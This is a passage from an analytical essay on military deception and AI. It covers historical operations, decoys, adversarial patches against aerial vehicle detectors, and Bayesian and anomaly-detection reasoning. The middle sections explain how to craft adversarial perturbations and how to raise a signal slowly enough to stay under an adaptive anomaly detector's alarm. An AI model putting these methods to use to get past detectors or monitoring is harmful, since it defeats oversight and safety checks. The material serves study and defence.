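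Cockade convinced one senior commander, Rundstedt, that the Allies would land at Boulogne, and he was angry with the high command for taking ten divisions from him. But the high command, not Rundstedt, decided where divisions went, and it did not expect an invasion in 1943.

Cockade also helped the Allies by leading the Germans to believe that there were 51 divisions in Britain when there were 17. Rein's collection describes it as a rehearsal in which the Allies practised their methods and measured German responses.

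### What an AI planner would need

Bacon compared six Allied deceptions and found seven conditions for success: control of the main channels, good intelligence with feedback, central direction, sound technique, a link to the military objective, secrecy and time. *Military Deception Reconsidered* (Martin, 2008) lists six principles from an earlier version of American joint doctrine: focus, objective, centralized control, security, timeliness and integration. Feedback is not one of them, but Martin argues that commanders need an information advantage, which she says includes both channels and feedback.

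Five of Bacon's six operations succeeded, so his list rests on a comparison with one failure, Cockade. The list does not easily explain that failure, because the British controlled the same agents and read the same decrypts in September 1943 as in June 1944. Those advantages were evidently not enough in 1943, when the story was less plausible and the people running the deception could not command the ships and aircraft they needed.

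The Germans in 1944 had few ways to check what they heard from Britain. Their aircraft seldom got through, so they relied on spies and radio interception, and the Allies fed false information to both. An AI planner would need a list of every channel that reaches the target, including those its own side cannot influence, and would have to compare the story with everything those channels might show. Software could be good at checking thousands of real movements, flights and transmissions against the story and flagging contradictions, a task for which Strangeways needed a large staff.

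It would also need to detect when control over what the enemy sees looks suspicious. Bacon reports that Rommel distrusted the Calais story because German aircraft could easily photograph FUSAG's area while defences over the rest of southern England were almost impenetrable. Rein's collection describes German photographic flights as rare, so Rommel may have had few examples to go on. His reasoning was still sound, and an enemy could apply it routinely with software that tracks how hard each piece of information was to get.

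**Feedback.** An AI planner would need separate evidence on whether the target has seen the story, whether he believes it and whether he is acting on it. Most armies will not have a source as good as Ultra. Troop movements are the easiest to observe, but they show only whether he is acting, and they may have other causes, as they did in Norway. A planner that learned from troop movements alone might attribute them to a false radio network that nobody had heard.

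The feedback also has to be genuine. German intelligence seemed to have excellent feedback on events in Britain because its agents answered every question, but the British were writing the answers. An enemy who discovers a deception can send false feedback by pretending to fall for it. A program that automatically adjusts its plan to each report would be easy to mislead, so it would need at least one source of feedback that the enemy does not know about.

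**Central direction.** The British had to bring together people who were not normally allowed to know one another's secrets. In 1942 the London Controlling Section coordinated its planning with MI5, which ran the agents, and MI6, which controlled Ultra. For Fortitude the Allies relaxed their security rules further. They told the radio deceivers and codebreakers the real invasion plan, and told the planners about Ultra.

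An AI planner would need the same access to the true plan, the agents' files and the intercepts. Without the true plan, it might invent a threat to the place its own side meant to attack. With all three, it would be the most valuable thing an enemy could steal. It would still have no authority over forces, so it could not have made the Royal Navy risk two battleships for Starkey. But it could have calculated early on that Starkey would look unconvincing without them, and a commander could then have supplied the ships or cancelled the operation.

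Deception takes time. Hitler's generals came to believe in 79 Allied divisions gradually. They counted 51 in 1943 and 55 in January 1944, when the true figure was 37. By D-Day, Garbo had been sending reports for more than two years. An AI planner could shorten the staff work, perhaps from weeks to hours, and could quickly rewrite the story when something went wrong, as the Allies had to when Patton moved. It could not shorten the time a source needs to earn trust, or the time the enemy's staff needs to notice a signal and persuade its commander. If it drafted stories faster than the enemy could absorb them, it would confuse him, which helps only if the aim is ambiguity.

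**A goal stated as an enemy action.** An AI planner could go wrong most easily here, because belief is more convenient to optimise than behaviour. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a planner has two stories for Camilla. Story A has a 90 per cent chance of being believed. If the Italians believe it, there is a 30 per cent chance that they send ten battalions away from Eritrea, which is the wanted move, and a 70 per cent chance that they withdraw ten battalions into it. Story B has only a 50 per cent chance of being believed, but if the Italians believe it, there is an 80 per cent chance of the wanted move and a 20 per cent chance of the unwanted one. If they disbelieve either story, nothing changes.

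A program that maximises belief picks story A. On average, story A adds 0.9 × (0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10) = 3.6 battalions to the garrison of Eritrea, while story B changes it by 0.5 × (0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 10) = −3 battalions. The more persuasive story makes the attack harder, and making it more persuasive would make the attack harder still.

To choose story B, the program needs an estimate of how the enemy would act on each belief, which requires knowledge of the enemy that skill at persuasion doesn't provide. Wavell's staff would have had to know how much the Italians valued Somaliland, how many troops they could spare and whether they thought they could hold it. They may have assumed the Italians would defend the colony because a British commander would have. A language model trained mostly on British and American accounts of war could make the same assumption.

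Whaley scored battles by how badly the victim misjudged the attack. In Camilla the Italians misjudged where the attack would come, so a program trained on those scores would probably make the mistake of counting the operation as a success.

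## Deceiving sensors and target-recognition software

The recognition software in a system like Maven makes different mistakes from people, because of the way it turns a picture into a label.

A digital image is a grid of numbers that record how bright each point is. A recognition model multiplies those numbers by weights, adds up the results and passes the sums through many more similar layers. Its developers set the weights by adjusting them on labelled examples until the correct labels score highest. The output is a label with a score between 0 and 1, such as "vehicle, 0.90", and usually a box around the object. The software reports the object only if the score passes a threshold, often about 0.5. Radar software can process the strength, timing and frequency of an echo in the same way, though many radars still follow rules that engineers wrote by hand.

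A target-recognition model's score depends on whatever features happened to separate the labels in its training examples. An article from the U.S. Naval Institute describes a hypothetical model trained on grey warships and on container ships in black, blue or green. If the model relies on colour, a navy could repaint a destroyer to get it labelled as a container ship.

A decoy imitates a vehicle's features where there is no vehicle. Altering a real vehicle's signature, for example with a coating that changes how much heat a tank gives off, hides its features or replaces them with those of another vehicle. Both methods can fool people too. An adversarial example is an input altered so that a machine-learning model gives a wrong result, but a person looking at the same picture may notice nothing wrong.

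A simplified model shows how this is possible. It adds up 10,000 pixel values, each multiplied by a weight of +0.01 or −0.01, and converts the sum *z* into a score with the formula 1/(1 + e^−*z*). A picture of a tank gives *z* = 2.2 and a score of 0.90. An attacker who knows the weights changes every pixel by 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, darkening those with positive weights and brightening the rest. Each change lowers *z* by only 0.0005, but together they lower it by 5, to −2.8, and the score falls to 0.06. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out and move *z* by about 0.05. Real models are far more complicated, but attackers can still calculate whether to brighten or darken each pixel.

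An army can only change what the enemy's camera photographs, not the individual pixels of the image, so the attack has to be a pattern printed on a vehicle. The pattern has to still work despite the effects of printing, weather and distance. Armies have used decoys in war for much longer than they have used such patterns.

### Decoys in Kosovo

In 1999 NATO bombed Yugoslavia for 78 days to stop its attacks on Kosovo Albanians. Yugoslav troops made fake tanks out of milk-carton material and set up wood-burning stoves with chimneys angled like gun barrels. Some decoys held water, which warmed in the sun and gave off heat like a vehicle.

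In *How fake guns and painting the roads fooled Nato*, Fisk (1999) reports that a Yugoslav military official told him missile crews fired, moved away and left a mock-up in their place. NATO needed at least 12 hours to find the launch point and bomb it, according to the official, so the crews moved every 12 hours. The official had a motive to exaggerate, but the method is sound because the real launch gave NATO true evidence of a launcher at that spot, and the mock-up only had to confirm it.

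Other measures rested on guesswork. The same official said that technicians had taken apart an unexploded Tomahawk cruise missile and concluded that it steered partly by heat. Reservists then burned tyres beside bridges and painted the road surfaces in coloured rectangles to vary the heat they gave off. Tomahawks do not home on heat, so the tyres were probably wasted. (The paint may have done some good by accident, because some Tomahawks compare a camera picture of the ground with a stored one.)

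As the bombing ended, the Pentagon announced that NATO had hit about 120 tanks and self-propelled guns. Yugoslavia admitted losing 13. NATO lowered its figure in September after reviewing the evidence, and in May 2000 Newsweek published much lower numbers from a draft by investigators who had searched the sites on foot.

| | Tanks and self-propelled guns | Armoured personnel carriers | Artillery and mortars |
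|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon, June 1999 | 120 | 220 | 450 |
| NATO review, September 1999 | 93 | 153 | 389 |
| Newsweek, May 2000 | 14 | 18 | 20 |
| Yugoslav army, June 1999 | 13 | 6 | 27 |

NATO's review covered 181 reported strikes on tanks and self-propelled guns. According to *Doubts still linger over Nato's war evidence* (Castle, 1999), investigators found 26 wrecks and accepted another 67 strikes as hits based on other evidence. They classed 19 reports as duplicates and nine as hits on decoys, and could not confirm the remaining 60.

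Nine decoys in 181 strikes is 5 per cent. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *True Blue* (2000), a defence of the review by a former Air Force consultant, gives a lower share for all types of target, with 25 decoys against 1,102 validated strikes. Both figures count only the decoys that somebody recognised. If all 60 unconfirmed strikes had also hit decoys, the first figure would rise to 69 of 181, or 38 per cent.

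Some of the 67 accepted hits may also have been on decoys. NATO accepted a pilot's report if one other source supported it, which could be the video from the pilot's own aircraft. A cockpit camera films the same decoy from the same height as the pilot, so it is not the kind of independent channel that makes deception harder under Jones's lemma.

Accounts disagree on whether the Yugoslavs removed the missing wrecks. The Air & Space Forces Magazine article argues that they brought in about a hundred heavy transporters and cleared the battlefield before the investigators started work in July. All 26 wrecks were beyond repair, as one would expect if the army had salvaged everything else. *Disjointed War*, a study by RAND, an American research organisation that works largely for the Pentagon, doubts this. The ground team had found no drag marks, although NATO's briefers had cited such marks as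 evidence. Yugoslavia had few heavy transporters, and its departing units looked in good order. Yugoslavia's arms-control declarations listed 1,025 tanks in 1999 and 1,016 in 2000. The study judged the damage relatively modest.

Haun (2019), in *Attacking Fielded Forces*, describes returning in 2010 to six targets he had attacked as an A-10 pilot over Kosovo. Villagers confirmed that he had destroyed a self-propelled gun, and said that the Serbs or NATO's peacekeepers had towed away other damaged vehicles. Six sites near main roads are not enough to establish the totals, but some vehicles were evidently removed. Newsweek's reply to its critics, printed in Air & Space Forces Magazine, quoted the investigators' view that crews had probably mistaken ordinary vehicles for armour. NATO therefore overcounted, partly because of decoys, but the records do not show how much of the excess came from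 decoys rather than from altitude, duplicate reports or wishful thinking.

Haun also points out that striking a decoy does not prove that it fooled the pilot. From above 10,000 feet, pilots often could not tell decoys from real targets, and they usually bombed anything that looked like a target. If it vanished when hit, it had probably been a decoy. Haun thinks this made sense because targets were rare and bombs plentiful, conditions in which a decoy does the attacker little harm.

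### Decoys in Ukraine

Ukraine has used decoys to draw fire from weapons that cost more than the decoys. In August 2022 Ukrainian officials told The Washington Post that wooden copies of HIMARS, an American truck-mounted rocket launcher, had drawn at least ten Russian cruise missiles. Russian drone crews had spotted the copies on camera and reported their positions.

The Russians tried to alter the signature of their Tu-95 bombers by laying car tyres over the wings, as satellite photographs showed in 2023. Some observers thought the tyres were padding against small drones. Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said in 2024 that tyres on the wings made it hard for many computer-vision models to recognise an aircraft. That is plausible, since tyres break up the outline of a wing and few training pictures would include them. Anyone with satellite pictures of the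 airfield can easily counter this by adding tyre-covered bombers to the training set.

Russia's largest decoy effort is in the air, where since 2024 it has mixed unarmed drones into its attacks by explosive-carrying Shahed-type drones. Maurin (2026), in *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare*, describes two models, the foam Gerbera and the wooden Parodiya. Both carry a Luneburg lens, a ball that focuses radar waves and reflects them back to their source, so that a small, light aircraft returns an echo like a Shahed's. Maurin says half of the drones in these attacks are decoys, while Yurii Ihnat, a spokesman for Ukraine's air force, has put the share at about 40 per cent. Maurin served in Ukraine and now runs a company that makes decoys, so he has a commercial interest in the subject.

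Each decoy costs less than $10,000. A Western surface-to-air missile costs between several hundred thousand and several million dollars, so a $500,000 missile fired at a decoy costs at least 50 times as much as its target. Ukraine has responded with interceptor drones such as the Sting, which costs about $2,500 and may be cheaper than the decoy.

The share of decoys also affects when it is worth firing. Suppose the defender cannot tell decoys from armed drones and every interceptor hits. If a fraction *d* of the drones are decoys, an armed one would do damage worth *D*, and an interceptor costs *C*, then firing pays when (1 − *d*) × *D* is greater than *C*. If half the drones are decoys and a missile costs $1 million, firing pays only when an armed drone would do more than $2 million of damage. With a Sting the figure is $5,000, so the defender should shoot at everything, as Haun did. There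 still have to be enough cheap interceptors, close enough to reach their targets.

Ground troops have also used sound and radio to deceive. Ryan and Singer (2025), in *The Future of Deception in War*, describe how drones dropped speakers playing recorded voices behind the Russian lines before a Ukrainian attack near the village of Lyptsi in December 2024. In January 2025 Maurin made a false radio call near Pokrovsk, pretending to be in a trench when it was unclear which side held it. Within two minutes a Ukrainian drone filmed two Russian soldiers coming out of a bunker to check, along with an unarmed man who was apparently their prisoner. The Ukrainians learned who held the trench and that the Russians were listening. The call deceived people, and Maurin says explicitly that he is proposing, and has not observed, that such tricks would affect automated classifiers.

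### Printed patterns against detection from the air

*Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, a 2022 RAND report by Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues, found that many adversarial attacks meant to hide objects were infeasible in operations. The attacker would need to know too much about the model and would have no practical way to apply the pattern. They pointed to older methods of hiding as the alternative. The many adversarial examples published by then had suggested that most military recognition systems were easy to fool. In separate tests with printed patches and overhead detection models, Hartnett and others also found the attack much harder than earlier work had implied.

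Experiments from 2025 and 2026 test this more directly. In *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, Woo and Lee (2026) used real cars. They designed patterns against YOLOv3, a widely used detector from 2018, with complete knowledge of its weights. They printed some as paper sheets about 1.2 by 0.8 metres for the roof and others as strips 3.2 metres long to lay around the car. They filmed a street from about 40 metres up and a car park from a drone at about 60 metres.

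A roof sheet cut the detector's average score to between 20 and 34 per cent of its normal value in the street, and to between 21 and 75 per cent in the car park. The strips had worked better than the roof sheet in computer simulations, but in the street they worked worse, leaving 43 to 75 per cent of the score, so an army that chose its camouflage by simulation alone would have picked the wrong design.

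These figures are average scores, so they do not show how many cars the detector missed. Any large sheet of paper on a roof also hides some of the car. In the simulations, the optimised roof pattern reduced the detector's accuracy on a standard scale from 56 to 6, but a random pattern of the same size reduced it to 20, which is about 70 per cent of the same drop.

In *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026) tested patterns limited to colours their printer could produce, which they identified by printing and scanning a chart of 216 colours. They compared each optimised pattern with an unoptimised one of the same size. In simulation against four object detectors, the optimised patterns hid at most 2.6 percentage points more vehicles than the unoptimised ones.

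The pattern worked better in simulation against some segmentation models, which label every pixel instead of drawing boxes. With the camera pointing almost straight down, success against one model fell from 69 per cent at heights of 19 to 30 metres to 4 per cent at 50 to 63 metres. A two-metre decal photographed at 5.6 centimetres per pixel is only about 36 pixels across. The pattern had 256 elements across, so the camera blurred about seven of them into each pixel's width.

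They then put printed decals on two die-cast model vehicles and photographed them from distances that matched the simulated heights. The detector found the vehicle in all 21 usable pairs of pictures, with and without the decal. The decal defeated the detector only once, in a closer shot outside the simulated range. If the true success rate were *p*, the chance of no successes in 21 attempts would be (1 − *p*)^21, which falls to 5 per cent when *p* is about 0.13. The test therefore rules out a high success rate but is too small to rule out the 12 per cent the simulation predicted.

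Patterns that cover the whole vehicle have done better, at least on small-scale model vehicles. *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks via a Joint Multi-Objective and Multi-Model Optimization* (2026) reports success rates of 66 to 73 per cent against three families of detector, using a 1:18 model car wrapped in printed film. In *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026), projected patterns defeated the detector in every test image, but there were few images. *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization* (2025) describes tests on 1:24 model cars, and its simulations use downward viewing angles of up to 60 degrees, which excludes the view from directly overhead. *VFACamou* (2026) applies the idea to clothing and reports that patterned fabric significantly reduces detection by drones.

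RAND's caution has held up fairly well. Printing is less of an obstacle than it seemed, since limiting the pattern to real inks made it stronger against three of the six ordinary segmentation models that Shrestha and colleagues tried. The number of pixels on the vehicle and knowledge of the enemy's model matter more. At the same viewing angle, the pattern's success ranged from 1 to 88 per cent across the segmentation models. An army that does not know which model the enemy uses, or when it was last updated, cannot tell how well its pattern will work. None of these experiments involved a military recognition system. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) adds that an attacker who can get into the enemy's network often has an easier way to disable an AI system than designing patterns for its cameras.

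### China's "counter-AI warfare"

China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) treats patterns and decoys as one part of a broader attack on enemy AI. Defense One's *To China's war planners, AI is just another thing to deceive* describes a doctrine that the army's newspaper, PLA Daily, set out under the name "counter-AI warfare". The doctrine calls for attacking three targets together.

Attacks on data change what the enemy's sensors collect. Troops use coatings, or emitters that imitate another vehicle's radar echo, heat and engine vibration, and they may also plant corrupted examples in the enemy's data. Attacks on algorithms exploit weaknesses in the model, using crafted inputs or manoeuvres that do not match the patterns it has learned. Attacks on computing power include strikes on data centres and communication links, and floods of electromagnetic noise and false signals that use up the enemy's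 processing capacity. A decoy can therefore be useful even if the software eventually rejects it, because processing it uses some of that capacity.

The reported exercise took place at night at the Zhurihe training ground in the Gobi Desert. The Blue side fired on what it took to be Red's artillery and appeared to destroy it. When Blue's guns began to move to avoid return fire, the controllers stopped the exercise and announced that Red had already destroyed more than half of them. Red's commander explained that he had put out decoy guns and the false signatures of units and troops. These had misled Blue's sensors and AI-assisted targeting into drawing Blue's fire, which revealed where its guns were.

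The plan followed the doctrine that a deception should aim to cause an enemy action. Red wanted Blue to shoot and benefited as soon as Blue did, whatever Blue's commanders later believed. The account is good evidence of how the PLA trains, but weak evidence of how well the method works, because it comes from the winning side of a Chinese exercise in which referees decided what had been destroyed. It also does not give the number of decoys, the type of targeting software or the share of Blue's mistakes that the software made.

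A PLA drone regiment mixed real and false targets in a drill in August 2023, and Chinese companies advertise inflatable radar vehicles with moving parts and camouflage that covers visible light, infrared and radar. PLA Daily has warned Chinese commanders against depending on their own AI, and recommends war games in which officers practise overruling its bad advice. In *Negative, suppression is VOID*, a thesis by a U.S. Marine officer, Strom (2021) gives a reason why other armies may also turn to deception. Gunfire makes soldiers take cover, but an autonomous weapon feels no fear, so troops can only damage it or deceive it.

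### When to use a trick that will stop working

Haun found that tactics in Kosovo rarely worked for more than a few days. Recognition software can adapt quickly too, because the enemy can photograph a decoy, label the pictures and retrain the software on them. Maurin hypothesizes that a false signature is useful only briefly, until the enemy has confirmed examples of it.

In *The Rational Timing of Surprise* (1979), the American political scientist Robert Axelrod analysed the general problem of when to use a secret resource if using it may expose it. The holder faces a series of occasions with varying stakes. Each time, he sees what is at stake and either uses the resource or keeps it for later. The best policy is to use it whenever the stakes exceed a certain threshold.

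Suppose that the stake *s* on each turn is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and that using the trick gains twice the stake. On every turn there is a 10 per cent chance that the trick becomes useless for unrelated reasons, such as a routine software update. If the commander uses it, it survives the exposure with probability *r*. Let *V* be the value of still having the trick at the start of a turn. Using it is worth 2*s* + 0.9*rV*, and keeping it is worth 0.9*V*. The two are equal at the threshold

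*T* = 0.45(1 − *r*)*V*.

A commander who follows this rule always has at least 0.9*V*, and gains an extra 2(*s* − *T*) whenever the stake is above *T*. Averaged over all stakes, the extra gain is (1 − *T*)². So *V* = 0.9*V* + (1 − *T*)², which gives *V* = 10(1 − *T*)², and therefore

*T* = 4.5(1 − *r*)(1 − *T*)².

If the trick survives nine uses in ten, the threshold is about 0.25, and the commander should use it on three turns out of four. If it survives only two uses in ten, the threshold rises to about 0.59, and he should use it on about two turns in five. Waiting for the right moments matters mainly for the fragile trick, raising its value from 1.22 with use every turn to 1.65. For the durable trick, the value rises from 5.26 to 5.60.

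The chance that the trick becomes useless even if nobody uses it matters just as much. If that chance rises from 10 to 50 per cent per turn, the threshold for the fragile trick drops from 0.59 to 0.23. The owner of a printed pattern designed against one version of the enemy's model should therefore use it early, since the next update may ruin it. An inflatable tank will probably stay useful longer, because it looks like a tank, and a model retrained to ignore it may start to miss real ones.

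Stakes also vary more in a real war than in this example. A few days matter far more than the rest, which favours saving a fragile trick for them. MI5 did this with Garbo, building up his credibility for years before the Normandy landings.

Armed forces can also wait too long to use a new countermeasure. Chaff is metal foil cut into strips, which aircraft drop to fill enemy radar screens with false echoes. Britain had it ready in 1942 and Germany had developed its own version, but each held back for fear the other would copy it. The RAF first used chaff over Hamburg on the night of 24 July 1943. It lost 12 of 791 bombers, or 1.5 per cent, compared with about 6 per cent in earlier raids on the city. The Germans changed their radars and fighter tactics, and British losses rose again within months.

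The simple model leaves out the risk that the enemy will copy a trick and use it against its inventor. That risk should raise the threshold for using the trick. But the Germans already had chaff, so keeping it secret protected the British very little while their bombers kept flying without it. An army holding back a new decoy or pattern should therefore ask whether the enemy already has one like it. This is likely for adversarial patterns, because the experiments are published.

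### Defences and their limits

The oldest defence is to use several types of sensor. A foam drone with a radar lens may match a Shahed on radar but look different to a camera, and a painted pattern does not change a vehicle's heat signature. Combining sensors makes deception more expensive, but deceivers can imitate the additional signals, as the Yugoslavs did with sun-warmed water and the PLA does with vibration emitters.

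Agreement between sources also helps only if they describe the same moment. On 12 May 1999 Haun attacked a Kosovo barn because intelligence had placed tanks in the village, the earthworks nearby looked military and heavy tracks led to the door. The evidence was accurate, but the Serbs had left the day before, and the bombs destroyed a farm family's tractor, car and 60 sheep. Nobody had tried to deceive him, but a deceiver could get the same result by moving the tanks out at night and leaving the tracks.

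Developers can defend a model with adversarial training, in which they generate attacked images as they train it, label them correctly and adjust the weights until the model gets them right. This works best against the kinds of attack the developers thought of, and it usually makes the model somewhat less accurate on ordinary images. Other defences search a picture for a suspicious patch and blur it or paint over it. Shrestha and colleagues tested no defences, but they suspect patterns like theirs would be harder to find, because many patch detectors look for sharp changes of colour and a pattern made for real cameras has fewer of them.

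Adjusting the detection threshold is simpler but involves a trade-off. When Shrestha and colleagues' pattern hid a simulated vehicle from a detector, the vehicle's score typically fell to between 0.42 and 0.49. Lowering the threshold to 0.4 would detect those vehicles, but it would also let through more decoys and more ordinary objects that look slightly like vehicles. Raising it has the opposite effect, so an enemy who uses both patterns and decoys can benefit from either setting.

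The remaining defence is to test the system in the field against people who are trying to fool it. The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, has run a programme called GARD on resistance to adversarial attacks, and Defense One recommends putting real and false targets into every major exercise. Useful tests need many trials. A system that never fails in 21 trials could still have a failure rate as high as 13 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below 1 per cent would take 299 trials without a failure, for each type of decoy, height and weather that matters.

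Test results for target-recognition software apply only to the decoys used in the test. The enemy chooses its decoys after seeing what the software can do, and may keep its best one hidden until it is needed.

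## Deceiving the intelligence estimate

A decoy that gets past recognition software adds one false report to thousands of others. Analysts, or their software, combine these reports into an estimate of what the enemy will do. The estimate can be wrong even when nearly all the reports are true, if a few false ones carry too much weight or the analysts start from a false assumption.

### Five reports or one source

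Suppose a German analyst in the spring of 1944 considers only two landing places, Calais and Normandy, and thinks Calais twice as likely. His odds are 2 to 1, or 67 per cent. An agent who names the right place three times in four then reports that the target is Calais. The chance of getting that report is 0.75 if the target is Calais and 0.25 if it is Normandy, so the report is three times as likely if the target is Calais. Under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, the analyst multiplies his odds by three, which raises them to 6 to 1, or 86 per cent.

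If four more agents with the same record name Calais, and each found out separately, he multiplies the odds by three another four times, giving 2 × 3⁵ = 486 to 1, or 99.8 per cent. But if the other four only repeated what the first had told them, he should have stopped at 86 per cent. By counting them separately, he thinks his chance of being wrong is about one in 490 when it is one in seven.

Repetition of a single report is hard to spot, because an agent's story can reappear as a newspaper item or a remark at an embassy dinner. Wirtz, an American scholar of strategic deception, notes that diplomats, academics and business travellers are convincing carriers of information they seem to have found by accident. Sensor fusion software can also treat repetition as confirmation. If two headquarters exchange maps and each adds the other's vehicles to its own evidence, a sighting can come back to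 the headquarters that reported it and be counted again, an error engineers call data incest.

The calculation changes again if the enemy may control the agent. If the chance of control is the same whichever place is the target, the result depends on what a controlled agent would say. The enemy might have him name Calais regardless of the real target, or name whichever place is not the target.

| Chance that the enemy controls the agent | Calais, if a controlled agent always says Calais | Calais, if a controlled agent always names the false target |
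|---|---|---|
| 0 | 86% | 86% |
| 10% | 83% | 81% |
| One third | 77% | 67% |
| 50% | 74% | 55% |
| 100% | 67% | 0% |

In the 50 per cent row, if a controlled agent always says Calais, the analyst gets a report naming Calais with probability 0.5 × 0.75 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.875 when Calais is the target, and 0.5 × 0.25 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.625 when Normandy is. The ratio is 1.4, which makes the odds 2.8 to 1. If a controlled agent always names the false target, the two probabilities are 0.375 and 0.625. The ratio is 0.6, so the odds fall to 1.2 to 1 and the analyst's confidence in Calais falls from 67 to 55 per cent. In this second case, a report naming Calais is evidence for Normandy once the chance of control passes one third.

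Agreement among the agents makes this worse. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that the enemy controls all five agents and has them name the false target. Otherwise they are honest and independent, and each is right three times in four. Honest agents will all name the right place only 24 per cent of the time, while controlled agents will always agree. When all five name Calais, the probability that it is the real target therefore drops to 32 per cent.

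Jones's lemma is named after R. V. Jones, the physicist who ran scientific intelligence for Britain's Air Ministry in the Second World War. Each additional independent channel makes deception harder. If a deceiver has an 80 per cent chance of faking or silencing each channel, and the chances are independent, he has a 51 per cent chance of succeeding against all of three channels and a 33 per cent chance against all of five.

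An army with many sources can still be easier to fool than it thinks, because every channel the deceiver controls looks like another confirmation, as the double agents in Britain did to the Germans. Its protection depends on how many channels the enemy could not have reached, and on giving those channels their proper weight. Suppose the Germans had obtained a genuine aerial photograph that was three times as likely if the Allies planned to land in Normandy as if they planned to land elsewhere. An analyst who knew that his five agents were one source would have lowered his confidence in a landing elsewhere from 86 to 67 per cent. One who had counted them as five sources would have lowered it only from 99.8 to 99.4 per cent, and would probably have dismissed the photograph as an anomaly.

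### Egypt's exercises, 1973

On 6 October 1973 Egypt and Syria attacked Israel, whose military intelligence had rated war as improbable until the day before. Israeli analysts were relying on an assumption they called the Conception. They believed that Egypt would not attack until it had long-range aircraft that could bomb Israeli airfields, and that Syria would not attack without Egypt.

The Conception began as a sound reading of good evidence. Ashraf Marwan, a son-in-law of the late President Nasser and an informant for Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, had supplied authentic documents showing that Egypt's leaders thought this way. But in October 1972 President Sadat told his generals that Egypt would go to war with the weapons it had. He wanted only a foothold on the far side of the Suez Canal, within range of anti-aircraft missiles on his own side. Egypt only had to hide that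 Israel's belief was no longer true, rather than plant a false one, which made this an unusually easy use of Magruder's principle.

An analyst who starts with a firm assumption can still hold it after seeing a lot of contrary evidence. Suppose an analyst puts the chance of an Egyptian attack without bombers at 1 in 1,000. Five independent warnings, each three times as likely if an attack is coming as if it is not, raise that estimate only to 20 per cent. Warnings of the same strength would raise the Calais estimate from 67 to 99.8 per cent.

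Egypt also conditioned the Israelis by calling up and releasing reservists about twenty times in 1973 and by repeatedly moving troops and bridging equipment to the canal for exercises. It disguised the last build-up as an exercise due to end on 7 October, and sent some reservists home two days before the attack.

In the spring of 1973, after warnings of war, Israel's chief of staff, David Elazar, put forces on alert and called up some reserves against the advice of the head of military intelligence, Eli Zeira. The alert is usually estimated to have cost about $35 million. No attack came, and Zeira's reputation rose. Sadat later wrote that he had never meant to attack that May and had been deceiving the Israelis. But he had good reason to present a postponement as a trick, and historians still disagree about whether he postponed a real attack or never planned one.

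A simple rule from the mathematician Laplace puts the chance that the next event breaks a run of *n* uneventful ones at 1/(*n* + 2). After twenty harmless exercises, that is 1 in 22, or 4.5 per cent. If each mobilisation cost $35 million, mobilising for every exercise would have been worthwhile if being caught unready cost more than $770 million. Israel lost more than 2,500 soldiers in the 1973 war, which also cost its economy billions of dollars. Those who advised against mobilising may therefore have been wrong, even if they were right that war was improbable.

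The rule is also too generous to the reassuring view, because it treats the exercises as draws from a lottery. Egypt chose which exercise would be real, after watching how Israel responded to the others. An army that only trains produces a run of harmless exercises, and so does an army that is preparing a surprise. The run therefore says almost nothing about which army is across the canal. (The battles that Whaley collected cannot settle how much false alarms help an attacker in general, for reasons given earlier.)

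Other evidence pointed to war. On 1 and 3 October a junior intelligence officer in Israel's southern command, Benjamin Siman-Tov, wrote that the exercise might be a cover for war, but his superior did not pass the papers up. On 4 and 5 October the Soviet Union flew its advisers' families out of Egypt and Syria. Israel also had secret listening devices on Egyptian communications, but Zeira kept them switched off for most of the crisis because he feared the Egyptians would find them. Elazar and the defence minister, Moshe Dayan, believed the devices were on, so they took the lack of warning from their best source as evidence of calm.

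### Slow jamming in the Channel, 1942

A signal that grows slowly can condition observers, just as repeated false alarms can. In February 1942 the Germans wanted to bring three large warships, the *Scharnhorst*, the *Gneisenau* and the *Prinz Eugen*, home from Brest through the English Channel, past British coastal radar. General Wolfgang Martini, who ran the German air force's signals service, had his stations jam the radars briefly at first, in a way that resembled atmospheric interference. Over several weeks the jamming grew longer and stronger. British operators got used to worsening reception, and many blamed the weather.

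The ships left Brest on the night of 11 February and were well up the Channel late the next morning when British fighter pilots recognised them. All three reached Germany, two of them damaged by mines. Jamming was one of several reasons the British detected them late. Radar sets had failed on the aircraft patrolling off Brest during the night, and the British expected the ships to pass Dover in darkness, but they passed at midday. One new radar at a coastal battery near Dover used a shorter wavelength that the Germans were not jamming. It tracked the ships well enough for the guns to open fire, though they hit nothing. This radar was an independent channel in the sense of Jones's lemma, but the British had too few like it.

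An anomaly detector, software that learns what is normal and raises an alarm at departures from it, can have the operators' weakness built in. A common design keeps a running average of the signal as its baseline. Each day it compares the new reading with the baseline, then moves the baseline a fraction *a* of the way towards the reading. If the signal climbs by *d* units a day, the gap between reading and baseline grows until it levels off at *d*/*a*.

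If *a* is 0.1 and the alarm sounds at a gap of 15 units, a sudden jump of 20 units sets it off at once. A rise of one unit a day never produces a gap of more than 10, so the interference can grow by 60 units in two months without setting off the alarm. An enemy can increase the interference by up to 1.5 units a day indefinitely and still not trigger it.

A detector with a fixed baseline would catch the rise on the sixteenth day, but it would also go off with every change of season and every new radio mast. It is better to add a second detector whose baseline adapts much more slowly. With *a* at 0.01, the alarm would come on the seventeenth day. The enemy would then have to move even more slowly, which takes longer and gives him more chance of being detected through other channels. Developers who regularly retrain a model on recent data face the same problem, because the enemy's activity last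 month becomes part of the model's baseline.

### Hamas's surprise of 7 October 2023

On 7 October 2023 about 5,000 attackers from Gaza, most of them from Hamas, the armed group that governed the territory, broke through Israel's border barrier. They killed nearly 1,200 people and took 251 hostages. Israel's intelligence services, among the most technically advanced in the world, had obtained the attack plan more than a year earlier.

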